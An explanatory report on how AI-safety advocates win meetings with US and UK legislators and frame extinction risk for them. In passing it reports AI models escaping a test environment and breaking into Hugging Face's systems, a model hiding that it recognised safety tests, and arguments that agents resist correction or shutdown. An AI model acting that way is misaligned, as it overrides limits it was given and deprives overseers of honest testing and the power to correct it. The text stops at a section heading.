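# How AI safety advocates engage legislators, and what each side asks of the other

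## Who meets legislators about AI risk, and how a legislator's office works

Since 2023, non-profit groups and volunteers who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have held hundreds of meetings with legislators or their staff, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Sometimes they meet the legislator, who may be a US representative or senator, a British MP, or a member of the House of Lords. More often they meet a staffer who handles the legislator's policy work. These meetings, called briefings, usually last 30 to 45 minutes. The advocates explain the danger as they understand it and then ask for something, which may be anything from signing a short statement to sponsoring a bill. AI companies also send lobbyists to the same offices, with far more funding.

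### The danger the advocates describe

The advocates base their case on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry about loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and the worst outcome they foresee is human extinction.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's abilities line by line. They train it on vast amounts of data and can only partly interpret the result, so they cannot simply inspect the system to check which aims it has acquired. Companies are meanwhile building agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human instruction. An agent with almost any goal will do better at it if nobody switches it off, so even a slightly misdirected agent has a reason to resist correction. It need not be conscious or malicious to do so. Leticia García Martínez says listeners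 often miss this point in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an account of her work for the campaign group ControlAI. People might be unable to correct a misdirected agent once it is more capable than they are.

A sceptic can dispute each step, doubting that superintelligence is near or even feasible, that training produces goals this hard to change, or that safeguards will fail to keep up.

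Some definitions of superintelligence settle part of the argument in advance. *Superintelligent AI*, a page on ControlAI's website, describes a system more powerful than any individual, company or nation. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion piece by ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, adds that no human can control it. A British bill of September 2026 defines superintelligence by its capability to neutralise or circumvent the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Anyone who accepts the second or third definition has already granted the loss of control, which leaves the question of whether anyone could build such a system, and how soon.

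Official bodies now express the worry too, with more hedging. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned in December 2025 that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The Labour peer Lord Hunt cites this passage in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure of containment, but far short of the irreversible loss of control that advocates fear.

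Most briefings lean on a single sentence from 2023. On 30 May of that year the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign. (Later descriptions often speak of Nobel laureates; Hinton and Hassabis won their prizes in 2024, the year after.)

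DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the sentence was deliberately short because, according to its preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and a succinct statement might open up discussion. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between two pseudonymous writers, Orpheus and hath, recounts how Orpheus, who had helped draft the sentence, began citing it as soon as it was out, during a series of some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023.

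The statement is so short, however, that it contains no policy, date or account of how extinction would happen. An advocate can fairly use it to show that eminent people, including some who are building the technology, take the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that they support a particular law. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for the industry to "pace" AI development, and Miotti dismissed that as no answer to the threat.

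### The groups and what they want

Several groups want to stop superintelligence from being built. ControlAI, which began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, wants to prohibit it worldwide and leave other AI development alone. Its paid policy advisers brief lawmakers, and its website helps members of the public write to their representatives. ControlAI drafted the British bill mentioned above, which Alex Sobel MP introduced, and has shared a draft with congressional offices of both US parties. It says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany. On its page about American work, ControlAI claims over 100 briefings since mid-2025, but it counts members of Congress and staff together, so the number of members briefed is unclear.

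PauseAI has a broader demand. It wants to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, until people can proceed safely. It is a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's press report *Pull the plug*. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, wants an international treaty, but says on its fundraising page that most of the good it does will probably come from making more moderate measures look acceptable. It relies on constituents, people who live in the area a legislator represents. By its own count, it has founded over 50 local groups in 25 states and held 194 meetings with lawmakers. In April 2026 it brought volunteers to Washington for *PauseCon US*, four days of lobbying training and visits to the offices of their own members of Congress.

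The movement was growing in the autumn of 2026. Volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, and reached 681 the week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes a march that hundreds of people joined. Some volunteers work outside the national groups. In *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, the founder of the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition describes spending two to six hours a week on the work and building a continuing relationship with one House member's staff.

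The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, is best known for open letters. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 it organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has worried about superintelligence since the early 2000s, turned towards public communication and policy in 2024 and also argues for an international halt.

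Other groups ask for rules that companies could accept. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says it wants to maintain US leadership in AI and protect against national security threats. Its priorities include chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware and preventing malicious use. A staffer who read only these aims might not guess that the Center wrote the extinction statement. The Fund's director, Varun Krovi, is a former congressional chief of staff, according to the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*.

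Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the widest remit of these groups, covering present-day harms and national security as well as emerging risks. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. ARI says in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from abroad; its donors include the Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving, two large philanthropic funders. It is also the group most like a conventional Washington lobby. It hires people with Capitol Hill careers and an outside lobbying firm, and its political action committee, which raises money for elections, was active in June 2026 (ARI PAC filing, 2026).

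Encode, formerly Encode Justice, grew out of student activism and has done much of its work in state legislatures. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, reports that Encode and the CAIS Action Fund both campaigned for a California AI safety bill. State work matters because state legislatures have been far busier with AI than Congress. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills introduced by legislators in 48 states in 2026 alone.

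The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) ran out of money in 2025, after about 400 congressional meetings. It never had more than ten full-time employees. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its mission as openly urging Congress to pass strong safety legislation, mainly mandatory audits of the most advanced systems. He also wrote one of the more detailed accounts of how congressional offices treat advocates. The account was an appeal for funds, which is a reason to treat its claims about CAIP's standing with some care.

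### Inside a congressional office

An advocate who asks to see a member of Congress will probably meet a staffer instead. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, written for citizens with no experience, tells them to expect this. Federal law lets a House member employ up to 18 permanent staff, plus four in temporary or part-time posts. Senators have no such cap, and their budgets rise with the population of their state. Only a few staff work on legislation, since others handle the press, scheduling and the local offices that help residents. PauseAI therefore advises volunteers to choose a meeting with the Washington office, even by video, over one in person in the district.

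Orpheus and hath rank the legislative posts by their usual influence, in the order below.

| Post | Usual work |
|---|---|
| Chief of staff | Runs the office and advises the member on politics and priorities |
| Legislative director | Oversees the policy staff and the member's bills and votes |
| Legislative assistant | Covers a set of policy areas, meets outside groups, prepares bills |
| Legislative correspondent | Answers constituents' letters, often with some minor policy areas |
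| Interns and fellows | Support the others; fellows sometimes bring specialist knowledge |

The ranking is only a rule of thumb. Somebody told Orpheus that every office is its own start-up, and an intern whom the member trusts on AI can have more influence than the title suggests. Most of the 2023 meetings were with assistants and correspondents, and a few were with legislative directors. Green-Lowe says that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior correspondent, because humouring visitors is easier than offending them. He considered repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers better evidence of a group's standing. The number of meetings, which is the figure most groups publish, is therefore weak evidence of standing unless one also knows whom the group met.

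A legislative assistant covers many subjects, and AI may be a small part of the job. Congress once got help with technology from its Office of Technology Assessment, which was created in 1972 and produced about 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has taken over some of that role and grown to more than 100 people. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but no replacement. Privately funded fellowships place technologists in some offices, though critics object to the fellowships' links with the industry. Outside groups, including companies, supply much of the remaining help.

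After a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee or committees responsible for the subject. The chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote, and most bills get neither. Committees also have their own staff, including lawyers called counsels, who work on and negotiate the wording of bills. An advocate with a specific bill may gain more from meeting one committee counsel than from meeting the offices of a dozen members who aren't on the committee.

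PauseAI's guide points volunteers to three committees in each chamber. In the Senate, they are Commerce, Science and Transportation; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs; and Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. In the House, they are Homeland Security; Education and the Workforce; and the science committee. The guide leaves out House Energy and Commerce, which is also relevant because it handles a good deal of consumer and technology law.

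### How a British office differs

British legislators have much less help. García Martínez, who briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, found that MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four. Peers often have less support, and some have no dedicated staff. These are her own observations, not official statistics, but they are consistent with who attended her meetings. She mostly met the legislators themselves, and held only eight further meetings with staffers alone.

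Kosar notes that in a parliamentary system civil servants do more of the policy development, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself. In Britain the government introduces most of the bills that become law and controls most of the time for debating them. An ordinary MP can question ministers, propose amendments or introduce a private member's bill, as Sobel did, but such a bill seldom passes without the government's help. Select committees, the permanent committees that examine each department, can take evidence and embarrass a minister, but they do not hold bills back the way a US committee chair can.

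Peers can also question ministers and amend bills, but they have no constituents, so telling them that voters are worried is less persuasive. A group like PauseAI US, which relies on residents visiting their own representatives, would have to work differently in the Lords.

### Tax status and lobbying disclosure

US tax law puts most of the American groups into one of two classes, named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, and its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying, which here means taking a position on legislation, may not be a substantial part of its work. A charity can explain AI risk to staffers as often as it likes, but asking them to co-sponsor a bill counts against the limit. PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), and the training it gives in "grassroots lobbying" is lawful within that limit.

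A 501(c)(4) may lobby as much as it wants to further its purpose and may do some election work, but its donors get no tax deduction. ARI and the CAIS Action Fund have this status, and CAIP had it. Green-Lowe valued the status because it let CAIP back particular laws and candidates.

It also allows a group to keep its donors' names from the public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objects that these donors can stay hidden even when the group passes money to super PACs, which may spend without limit on campaign advertising but must normally name their funders. Its example is Public First Action, a newer 501(c)(4) that favours AI safeguards and is tied to three political action committees. The group said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).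 When Transformer wrote, the only publicly known donor was Anthropic, an AI company, which gave $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 generally covers paid lobbyists who make more than one lobbying contact for a client, if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their time for that client over three months. An organisation whose own employees lobby need not register them if it spends less than a threshold, which has been $16,000 a quarter since January 2025. The Act does not cover unpaid volunteers. An outside firm files separately for each client, as Neil Hill Global Strategies did for ARI, and the forms list a lobbyist's recent government jobs. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation*, drawn from such filings, shows that ARI's Doug Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar.

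Based on lobbying filings, Transformer puts 2025 lobbying spending on all subjects, not only AI, at $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, $16.5 million for Google and $26 million for Meta. The filings list the chambers and agencies a lobbyist contacted but not the individual offices, so nobody can use them to check a group's claim about how many legislators it met.

The UK register is narrower still. Under a 2014 Act, it covers consultant lobbyists, who are paid to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of a client. It excludes people who lobby for their own employer, as well as conversations with MPs and peers who are not ministers, so an adviser on ControlAI's staff can brief any number of those MPs and peers without appearing on it. The Scottish Parliament's register is stricter. It covers paid in-house staff who speak to its members face to face, but exempts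 most organisations with fewer than ten full-time employees.

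## How advocates get a meeting

Legislators and their staff receive more meeting requests than they can accept, and they favour people who offer something they need. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying in Washington, this is electoral support, including donations, or information that helps with policy. Most groups worried about AI risk have little money to give candidates, and the charities among them cannot legally give any, so they rely on information and on constituents.

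Advocates are competing for so little time that a single briefing could use up all that a congressional staffer has for AI in a year. Green-Lowe has estimated that the average staffer may have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about the subject, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay by a former CAIP staff member.

### Cold outreach

The easiest way to ask for a meeting is cold outreach, which means contacting an office the advocate has no connection to. ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it started in Westminster in December 2024. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and left her with few people to approach. She then tried cold outreach, and more members accepted than she had expected. She found that many valued a 45-minute briefing because neither they nor their staff had time to research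 the subject.

Much of the work was following up. García Martínez assumed that people who ignored one or two emails were busy rather than firmly opposed, so she kept writing. She reported that nobody got angry and some people thanked her. She also got meetings by recognising parliamentarians in the lobby and greeting them by name.

ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings in the UK by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza and a co-author, who compared its campaign with eight other British ones. Its team of about three full-time staff averaged roughly ten meetings a month. ControlAI's head, Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), says the British campaign began with cold outreach to all lawmakers. Westminster and the devolved legislatures have roughly 1,700 members, which would suggest that about one in ten took a meeting. This estimate is crude because some of the meetings came through other routes.

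The same method has since produced meetings elsewhere with even fewer staff. lgonza and the co-author report that one ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. In the US, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. These numbers come from ControlAI, but they give the breakdown missing from its page on American work, and they suggest that cold outreach to Congress mostly reaches staffers.

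Orpheus had the same experience in 2023. Before going to Washington, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one fairly prominent figure told Orpheus outright not to do it. Orpheus went anyway and sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy. It included Orpheus's affiliation with the Center for AI Safety, a line or two about the Center, and a note that Orpheus was preparing a response to a government consultation on AI accountability. The email and some introductions led to the 50 to 70 meetings described earlier.

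The timing helped a great deal. ChatGPT was about six months old, and many staffers urgently wanted someone to explain AI to them. Orpheus and hath report that Orpheus thought the same email on another subject would have produced far fewer meetings, and that nobody could tell how long the interest would last. An advocate who sends the same email in late 2026 is writing to offices that hear about AI from many more people.

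A cold email also gives the advocate little control over who answers, and the offices with the most time for visitors may have the least influence over a bill. A commenter on Orpheus and hath's dialogue, who had once worked on domestic AI policy, argued that staffers spend much of their time making interest groups feel heard. The commenter thought Orpheus succeeded by moving from one contact to the next until a few valuable ones turned up. Orpheus similarly counted about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation.

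### Introductions and invitations

Getting an introduction takes very little effort once the advocate has had a first meeting. García Martínez tries to end each briefing by asking whether a colleague might be interested. She then contacts the colleague herself, and asks the first parliamentarian for an introduction only if she has trouble getting through. In Washington, some staffers introduced Orpheus to people they knew, and a few arranged a total of two introductions to members of Congress.

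People tend to introduce advocates to colleagues who think as they do, so a group that relied on introductions could end up with contacts mostly in one wing of one party. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, perhaps partly because it began by writing to everyone.

Occasionally a legislator invites the advocates. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Sanders, an independent senator, would bring senators of both parties together on 16 September 2026 for an hour with Geoffrey Hinton, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the physicist and FLI co-founder Max Tegmark. Sanders could ask his colleagues to attend in person, but few advocates have Hinton's reputation, so a new group can't plan on getting a meeting this way.

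### Panels and happy hours

CAIP used events to meet staffers who would not otherwise have heard of it. It held panels in Congress on AI's overlap with subjects the staffers already covered, such as education, music or national security, and invited experts with strong credentials and differing views. Green-Lowe says the main purpose was to make new contacts, though he also found that looking closely at almost any use of AI brought up some of the dangers. CAIP's *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* describes an early panel that addressed the dangers directly, including the possibility that a model built to answer innocent questions could also help design new weapons.

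*And the need for more AIS advocacy work* reports that CAIP held eight of these briefings, which reached over 150 staffers. That is about 19 per event, though some people may have come more than once. CAIP wrote a report to accompany each briefing, so a panel took far more work than an email. Its happy hours were simpler events where staffers, researchers and other people in AI policy met over drinks. There, CAIP's employees could talk to people they might never have reached by asking for an appointment.

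Some experimental evidence supports meeting officials socially. In *Social Lobbying*, a lobbying firm in a US state legislature randomly chose which legislators to lobby outside the office, and those legislators more often publicly supported the policy it wanted. *Limits of Lobbying* (Zelizer 2022) summarises related findings that lobbying a legislator's staff changed the legislator's position when the lobbyist took the staff to dinner, but not when they talked in the capitol building. A happy hour is less structured than a dinner and leaves less time for each guest, so CAIP's events may not have had the same effect.

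The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) also courted the press, partly because staffers who had read about the group were more likely to accept a meeting and arrive with an open mind, according to Green-Lowe. With an average of about six full-time staff, CAIP held 20 events and just over 400 meetings in nearly two years. It aimed to meet most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. After it ran out of money, CAIP said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to start again. That sum is a rough guide to the cost of a permanent presence in Washington, since it would have paid for drafting legislation and other work as well as meetings.

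### Constituents and local coalitions

Constituents have a claim on a legislator's time that visiting experts lack. Every US citizen living in a state can approach the offices of their representative and two senators. PauseAI's guide tells volunteers to look for a meeting form on the legislator's website, or to email or phone if there isn't one. It also tells them to call after two weeks without a reply, and to allow four to six weeks between the first request and the meeting. PauseAI promises that anyone persistent enough will get a meeting.

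The founder of the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition thinks a newcomer could be quicker, going from starting a local group to a first meeting in about a month. The coalition was still small when it first met with a legislative assistant, with members including the local League of Women Voters and the musicians' union, but it was credible enough. A simple website listing the members was enough proof of support. The founder had expected to need at least fifteen member organisations before an office would take the coalition seriously.

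The assistant had already been urging the representative to take AI risk more seriously, but he said he first needed to see that his constituents considered it a top priority. A local coalition can help a sympathetic staffer answer this objection, although a musicians' union, for example, can join even if most of its members don't rank extinction risk above their other concerns. The founder acknowledges that this is one group's experience. It began with a staffer who was already worried, and other offices have been slower to reply.

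PauseAI prefers to start with the Washington office. The founder would rather visit the local office first, where an appointment is often available within a week, and ask there for the contact details of the Washington staffer who covers AI. A volunteer with one afternoon and a bill to discuss is probably better off speaking to the Washington office, while someone hoping to stay in touch for years may benefit from meeting the local staff first.

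CAIP built a network of local AI safety groups covering 25 colleges, because Green-Lowe thought that a single university's group could seem naive but that staffers would find 20 of them harder to dismiss. Constituents can also help paid advocates get meetings. The first request on one volunteer's cheat sheet for meetings is for the office to arrange two further briefings, a classified one from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a policy one from ControlAI.

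An experiment with state legislators, *Getting a High Heel in the Door* (2020), offers some independent evidence that constituents help advocates get meetings. Women legislators were twice as likely as men to respond to a plain meeting request from a women's issue group. When the request signalled that the group had mobilised constituents, men's likelihood of responding doubled. Legislators with less natural interest in the subject apparently paid more attention when voters were involved, which is encouraging for advocates whose subject few legislators know well. The result may not carry over from women's issues to AI risk.

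### Emails from the public

ControlAI's website lets people send a message to their representatives in a few minutes. Andrea reported that by January 2026, over 30,000 people in the US and UK had used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages. On the page about its US work, ControlAI now claims over 195,000 messages to US elected officials alone.

ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK, and the British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author credit these emails with roughly 5 to 10 of the 125 parliamentarians who had signed ControlAI's campaign statement by May 2026, or about one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The estimate is hard to check because a parliamentarian who signs after receiving an email may also have heard about the campaign from a colleague. The emails may also have made some members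 more willing to accept a briefing, which the estimate would not count.

Sending another email takes ControlAI very little effort, so even a yield this low might be worthwhile. But in a congressional office, mass mail usually goes to the legislative correspondent, who may not work on AI policy. Researchers have tested whether such messages change votes, but for other causes.

### Whether donors get better access

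Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested how much describing visitors as donors affects their access to congressional officials. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, sought support for a bill to ban a chemical. It approached 191 House members, all from one party, who had not co-sponsored the bill. In each district, it first found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and agreed to attend a meeting.

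The researchers then sorted the offices into 64 small groups, matched on features such as voting record and years in Congress, and randomly picked one office from each. CREDO emailed those 64 offices to ask for a meeting with "local campaign donors", and sent the other 127 almost the same email with "local constituents" instead. The people who would attend were donors in both cases, and CREDO did not suggest that they had given money to that particular representative. It sent one reminder after three business days and did not phone to press for a meeting. The researchers counted three weeks of silence as a refusal.

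| Most senior person who agreed to attend | Told "constituents" | Told "campaign donors" | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

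The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the wording had no effect. Donors were not clearly more likely to get a meeting, but they were more than three times as likely to get one with senior staff or the member. That effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because few offices granted senior meetings (12 of 64 for donors, 7 of 127 for the comparison group). One sentence in the paper mislabels the shares of offices that refused a meeting, 56.7% and 51.6%, as the shares that agreed.

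The experiment cannot show why the word mattered. The offices may have hoped for donations, or they may have assumed that donors knew or cared more about the bill. The experiment does not measure the value of being a constituent, since the visitors in both groups were local. It also leaves open whether better access leads to influence. Only nine representatives co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and some of them had never answered the request.

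AI safety volunteers can use the "constituents" column as a check on PauseAI's optimism. After two emails, 43% of offices gave a meeting with somebody, but only 31% gave one with someone at least as senior as a legislative assistant or district director. Kalla and Broockman thought that phone calls or visits would have secured more meetings. A new local group might do worse, though, because CREDO was a large organisation writing to legislators it described as sharing its supporters' politics.

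Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better. But officials are legally required to answer records requests, while a congressional office can refuse a meeting for any reason, so this finding does not contradict the earlier result on donors.

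### How much access the industry has

AI companies can offer legislators information that outside advocates do not have. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic was withholding one of these models from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A committee that wanted to know what the model could do therefore had reason to ask the company.

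Congress keeps no public count of such meetings, but British ministers have to disclose theirs with outside organisations. lgonza and the co-author went through the disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025 and counted at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry or its supporters across all departments. They put 314 of these at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or about five a week. Industry outnumbered everyone else there by 8.7 to 1, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting in any department. (The department's figures do not fit together neatly: 28 meetings at 8.7 to 1 would mean about 244 with industry, well short of 314.)

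The disclosures are official, but the two writers decided which meetings concerned AI and who counted as industry. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI commented on their draft, and the piece recommends giving ControlAI more money. The writers disclose all of this and warn against treating the 530 meetings and ControlAI's 160 or so as comparable.

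Ministers can change government policy, and part of their job is to hear from companies it will affect. Backbenchers, the MPs who are not ministers or opposition spokespeople, are mostly limited to asking questions, signing statements and proposing amendments. One meeting with the science secretary could therefore matter more than dozens with backbenchers, but it could also be a routine conversation about a data centre that doesn't cover safety rules.

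Nobody has comparable figures for backbenchers, because MPs do not have to disclose whom they meet. ControlAI can publish its own total, but the companies' total is unknown, although several of the MPs and staffers whom García Martínez briefed told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI.

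## How the risk is presented in a meeting

Most legislators who accept a briefing know AI mainly as a chatbot. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI and used it for little more than basic tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An advocate has 30 to 45 minutes to introduce the possibility of human extinction to people with this level of familiarity.

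ControlAI's advisers have described their method in the most detail, and US volunteers have borrowed from it. The plan below comes from *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, notes for an American volunteer to keep in view during a half-hour meeting.

| Minutes | What the advocate does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Thanks the host and establishes some credibility |
| 2–7 | Shows who is concerned, using the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement |
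| 7–14 | Explains how developers make AI, the race to superintelligence and the lack of safety guarantees |
| 14–22 | Turns to solutions, with polls, other countries' actions and historical precedents |
| 22–30 | Takes questions, makes the ask and requests introductions |

The danger itself gets only 12 of the 30 minutes. García Martínez explains why a briefing should not spend longer on it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (February 2026 update). A parliamentarian once stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask what one member could do about it, and added, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions possible actions much earlier.

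García Martínez prepares by searching Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for what the member has already said about AI. Two advisers usually attend, so one can concentrate on rapport and the other on the argument. At one short meeting, she turned down an MP's offer of coffee because the queue was long, but her colleague accepted. The colleague told her afterwards that people who rush through their talking points look as if they want to sell something and leave.

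### Opening with the signatories

An adviser who opens by saying that AI could cause human extinction invites the reply "How so?" and then has to prove the claim on her own authority. García Martínez felt that she lacked the standing to do this, so she quotes the 2023 statement instead. She hands over the list of signatories and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, then points out the heads of the AI companies. Some parliamentarians read down the list and remark on a name they know, such as Bill Gates. If they seem surprised or uneasy, she says that she felt the same and wondered what was driving the concern, then explains the reasons for it.

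On loss of control in particular, she can also cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. She can also quote Peter Kyle, who as the UK's science secretary told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic. It must be avoided at all costs." An MP may find it easier to agree with a minister than with a campaigner.

Legislators rely on experts for most technical subjects, so this is a reasonable way to show that the risk deserves their attention. But advocates can easily overstate the agreement among experts. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* answers "experts disagree" by saying that they disagree only about how large the risk is, from 10% to 50%, and how soon it will arrive. Some experts have dismissed the extinction risk altogether, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and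 Bengio. A legislator who knows LeCun's view would have good reason to doubt the volunteer's other claims.

### "AI is grown, not built"

The advocate then has to explain why the people making a technology would be afraid of it. ControlAI's short answer is that "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system and do not write its abilities. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist shutdown. Before they heard this, they could reasonably have assumed that the company would just delete the faulty code.

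This is why the explanation comes before any talk of scheming, meaning an AI system secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. García Martínez cites MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people explaining something usually go back one step when they need to go back at least two. She also avoids terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", or describes what they refer to instead.

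The wording has to be memorable because a parliamentarian who supports a campaign will have to explain the decision to constituents and colleagues, and can't just say that the campaigners were likeable and persuasive. García Martínez thinks a very detailed argument might persuade someone during the meeting and then be forgotten. Her other short message is that companies are developing agents as well as tools.

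Developers have more influence than the slogan's word "grown" suggests, because they choose the training data, reward some kinds of behaviour, test the results and add safeguards. Advocates also like to quote Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying that people "maybe" understand 3% of how these systems work. He was speaking loosely on a podcast, and there is no agreed way to measure such a percentage. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* omits the "maybe" and states that the creators understand about 3%.

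### Bridges, drugs and aircraft

ControlAI's advisers also compare AI with technologies that governments already regulate. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load. Drug companies test a new medicine in several phases before a regulator approves it, and aircraft makers need certification before they carry passengers. García Martínez sets the argument out in three lines:

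1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors are subject to strict safety standards.
3. Therefore, AI should also be subject to strict safety standards.

Most people already accept that someone should test an aircraft before they board it, so the advocate doesn't have to defend regulation in general. García Martínez finds that legislators usually understand the point without an example. She keeps any example short, because the conversation can turn to bridges and take up the meeting.

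The second premise is accurate, but the conclusion follows only if those standards do more good than harm. A legislator who thinks that drug approval takes too long, or that safety rules have made nuclear power needlessly expensive, can accept the premise and still not want similar standards for AI.

The first premise is harder to defend. Engineers can specify the load a bridge must carry and calculate whether it will hold, but nobody has a comparable measure of how likely an AI system is to resist control. This makes AI more worrying than a bridge, but it also leaves regulators without a clear test for developers to pass.

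Drugs are a closer match, because companies often cannot fully explain how a medicine works and have to rely on trials. However, a medicine cannot recognise that it is in a trial. Alon Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), a paper for advocates to leave with congressional offices, cites Anthropic's finding that one of its models recognised it was being tested in 29% of safety audits without saying so. A system that can do this might behave well only during tests.

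Aircraft regulators have learned a great deal from investigating crashes. If people permanently lost control of AI, as the advocates fear, there might be nobody able to apply the lesson.

The comparison also leaves open when the developer has to prove that a system is safe. Inspecting a bridge before it opens corresponds to checking an AI model before a company releases it. But advocates also fear losing control of a model while the company is developing or testing it, before a rule about release would apply. The rules on drug trials suit advocates' purpose better because a company needs permission before it gives people an experimental drug.

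Finally, the analogy supports a weaker policy than ControlAI wants. Governments allow bridges, drugs and aircraft once their makers have shown them to be safe enough. To justify prohibiting superintelligence, the advocate has to add that nobody currently knows how to show it would be safe. If a legislator accepts this, an ordinary safety rule amounts to a ban for now. A legislator who doesn't is more likely to favour the mandatory audits that CAIP proposed.

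### Polls, press cuttings and a research example

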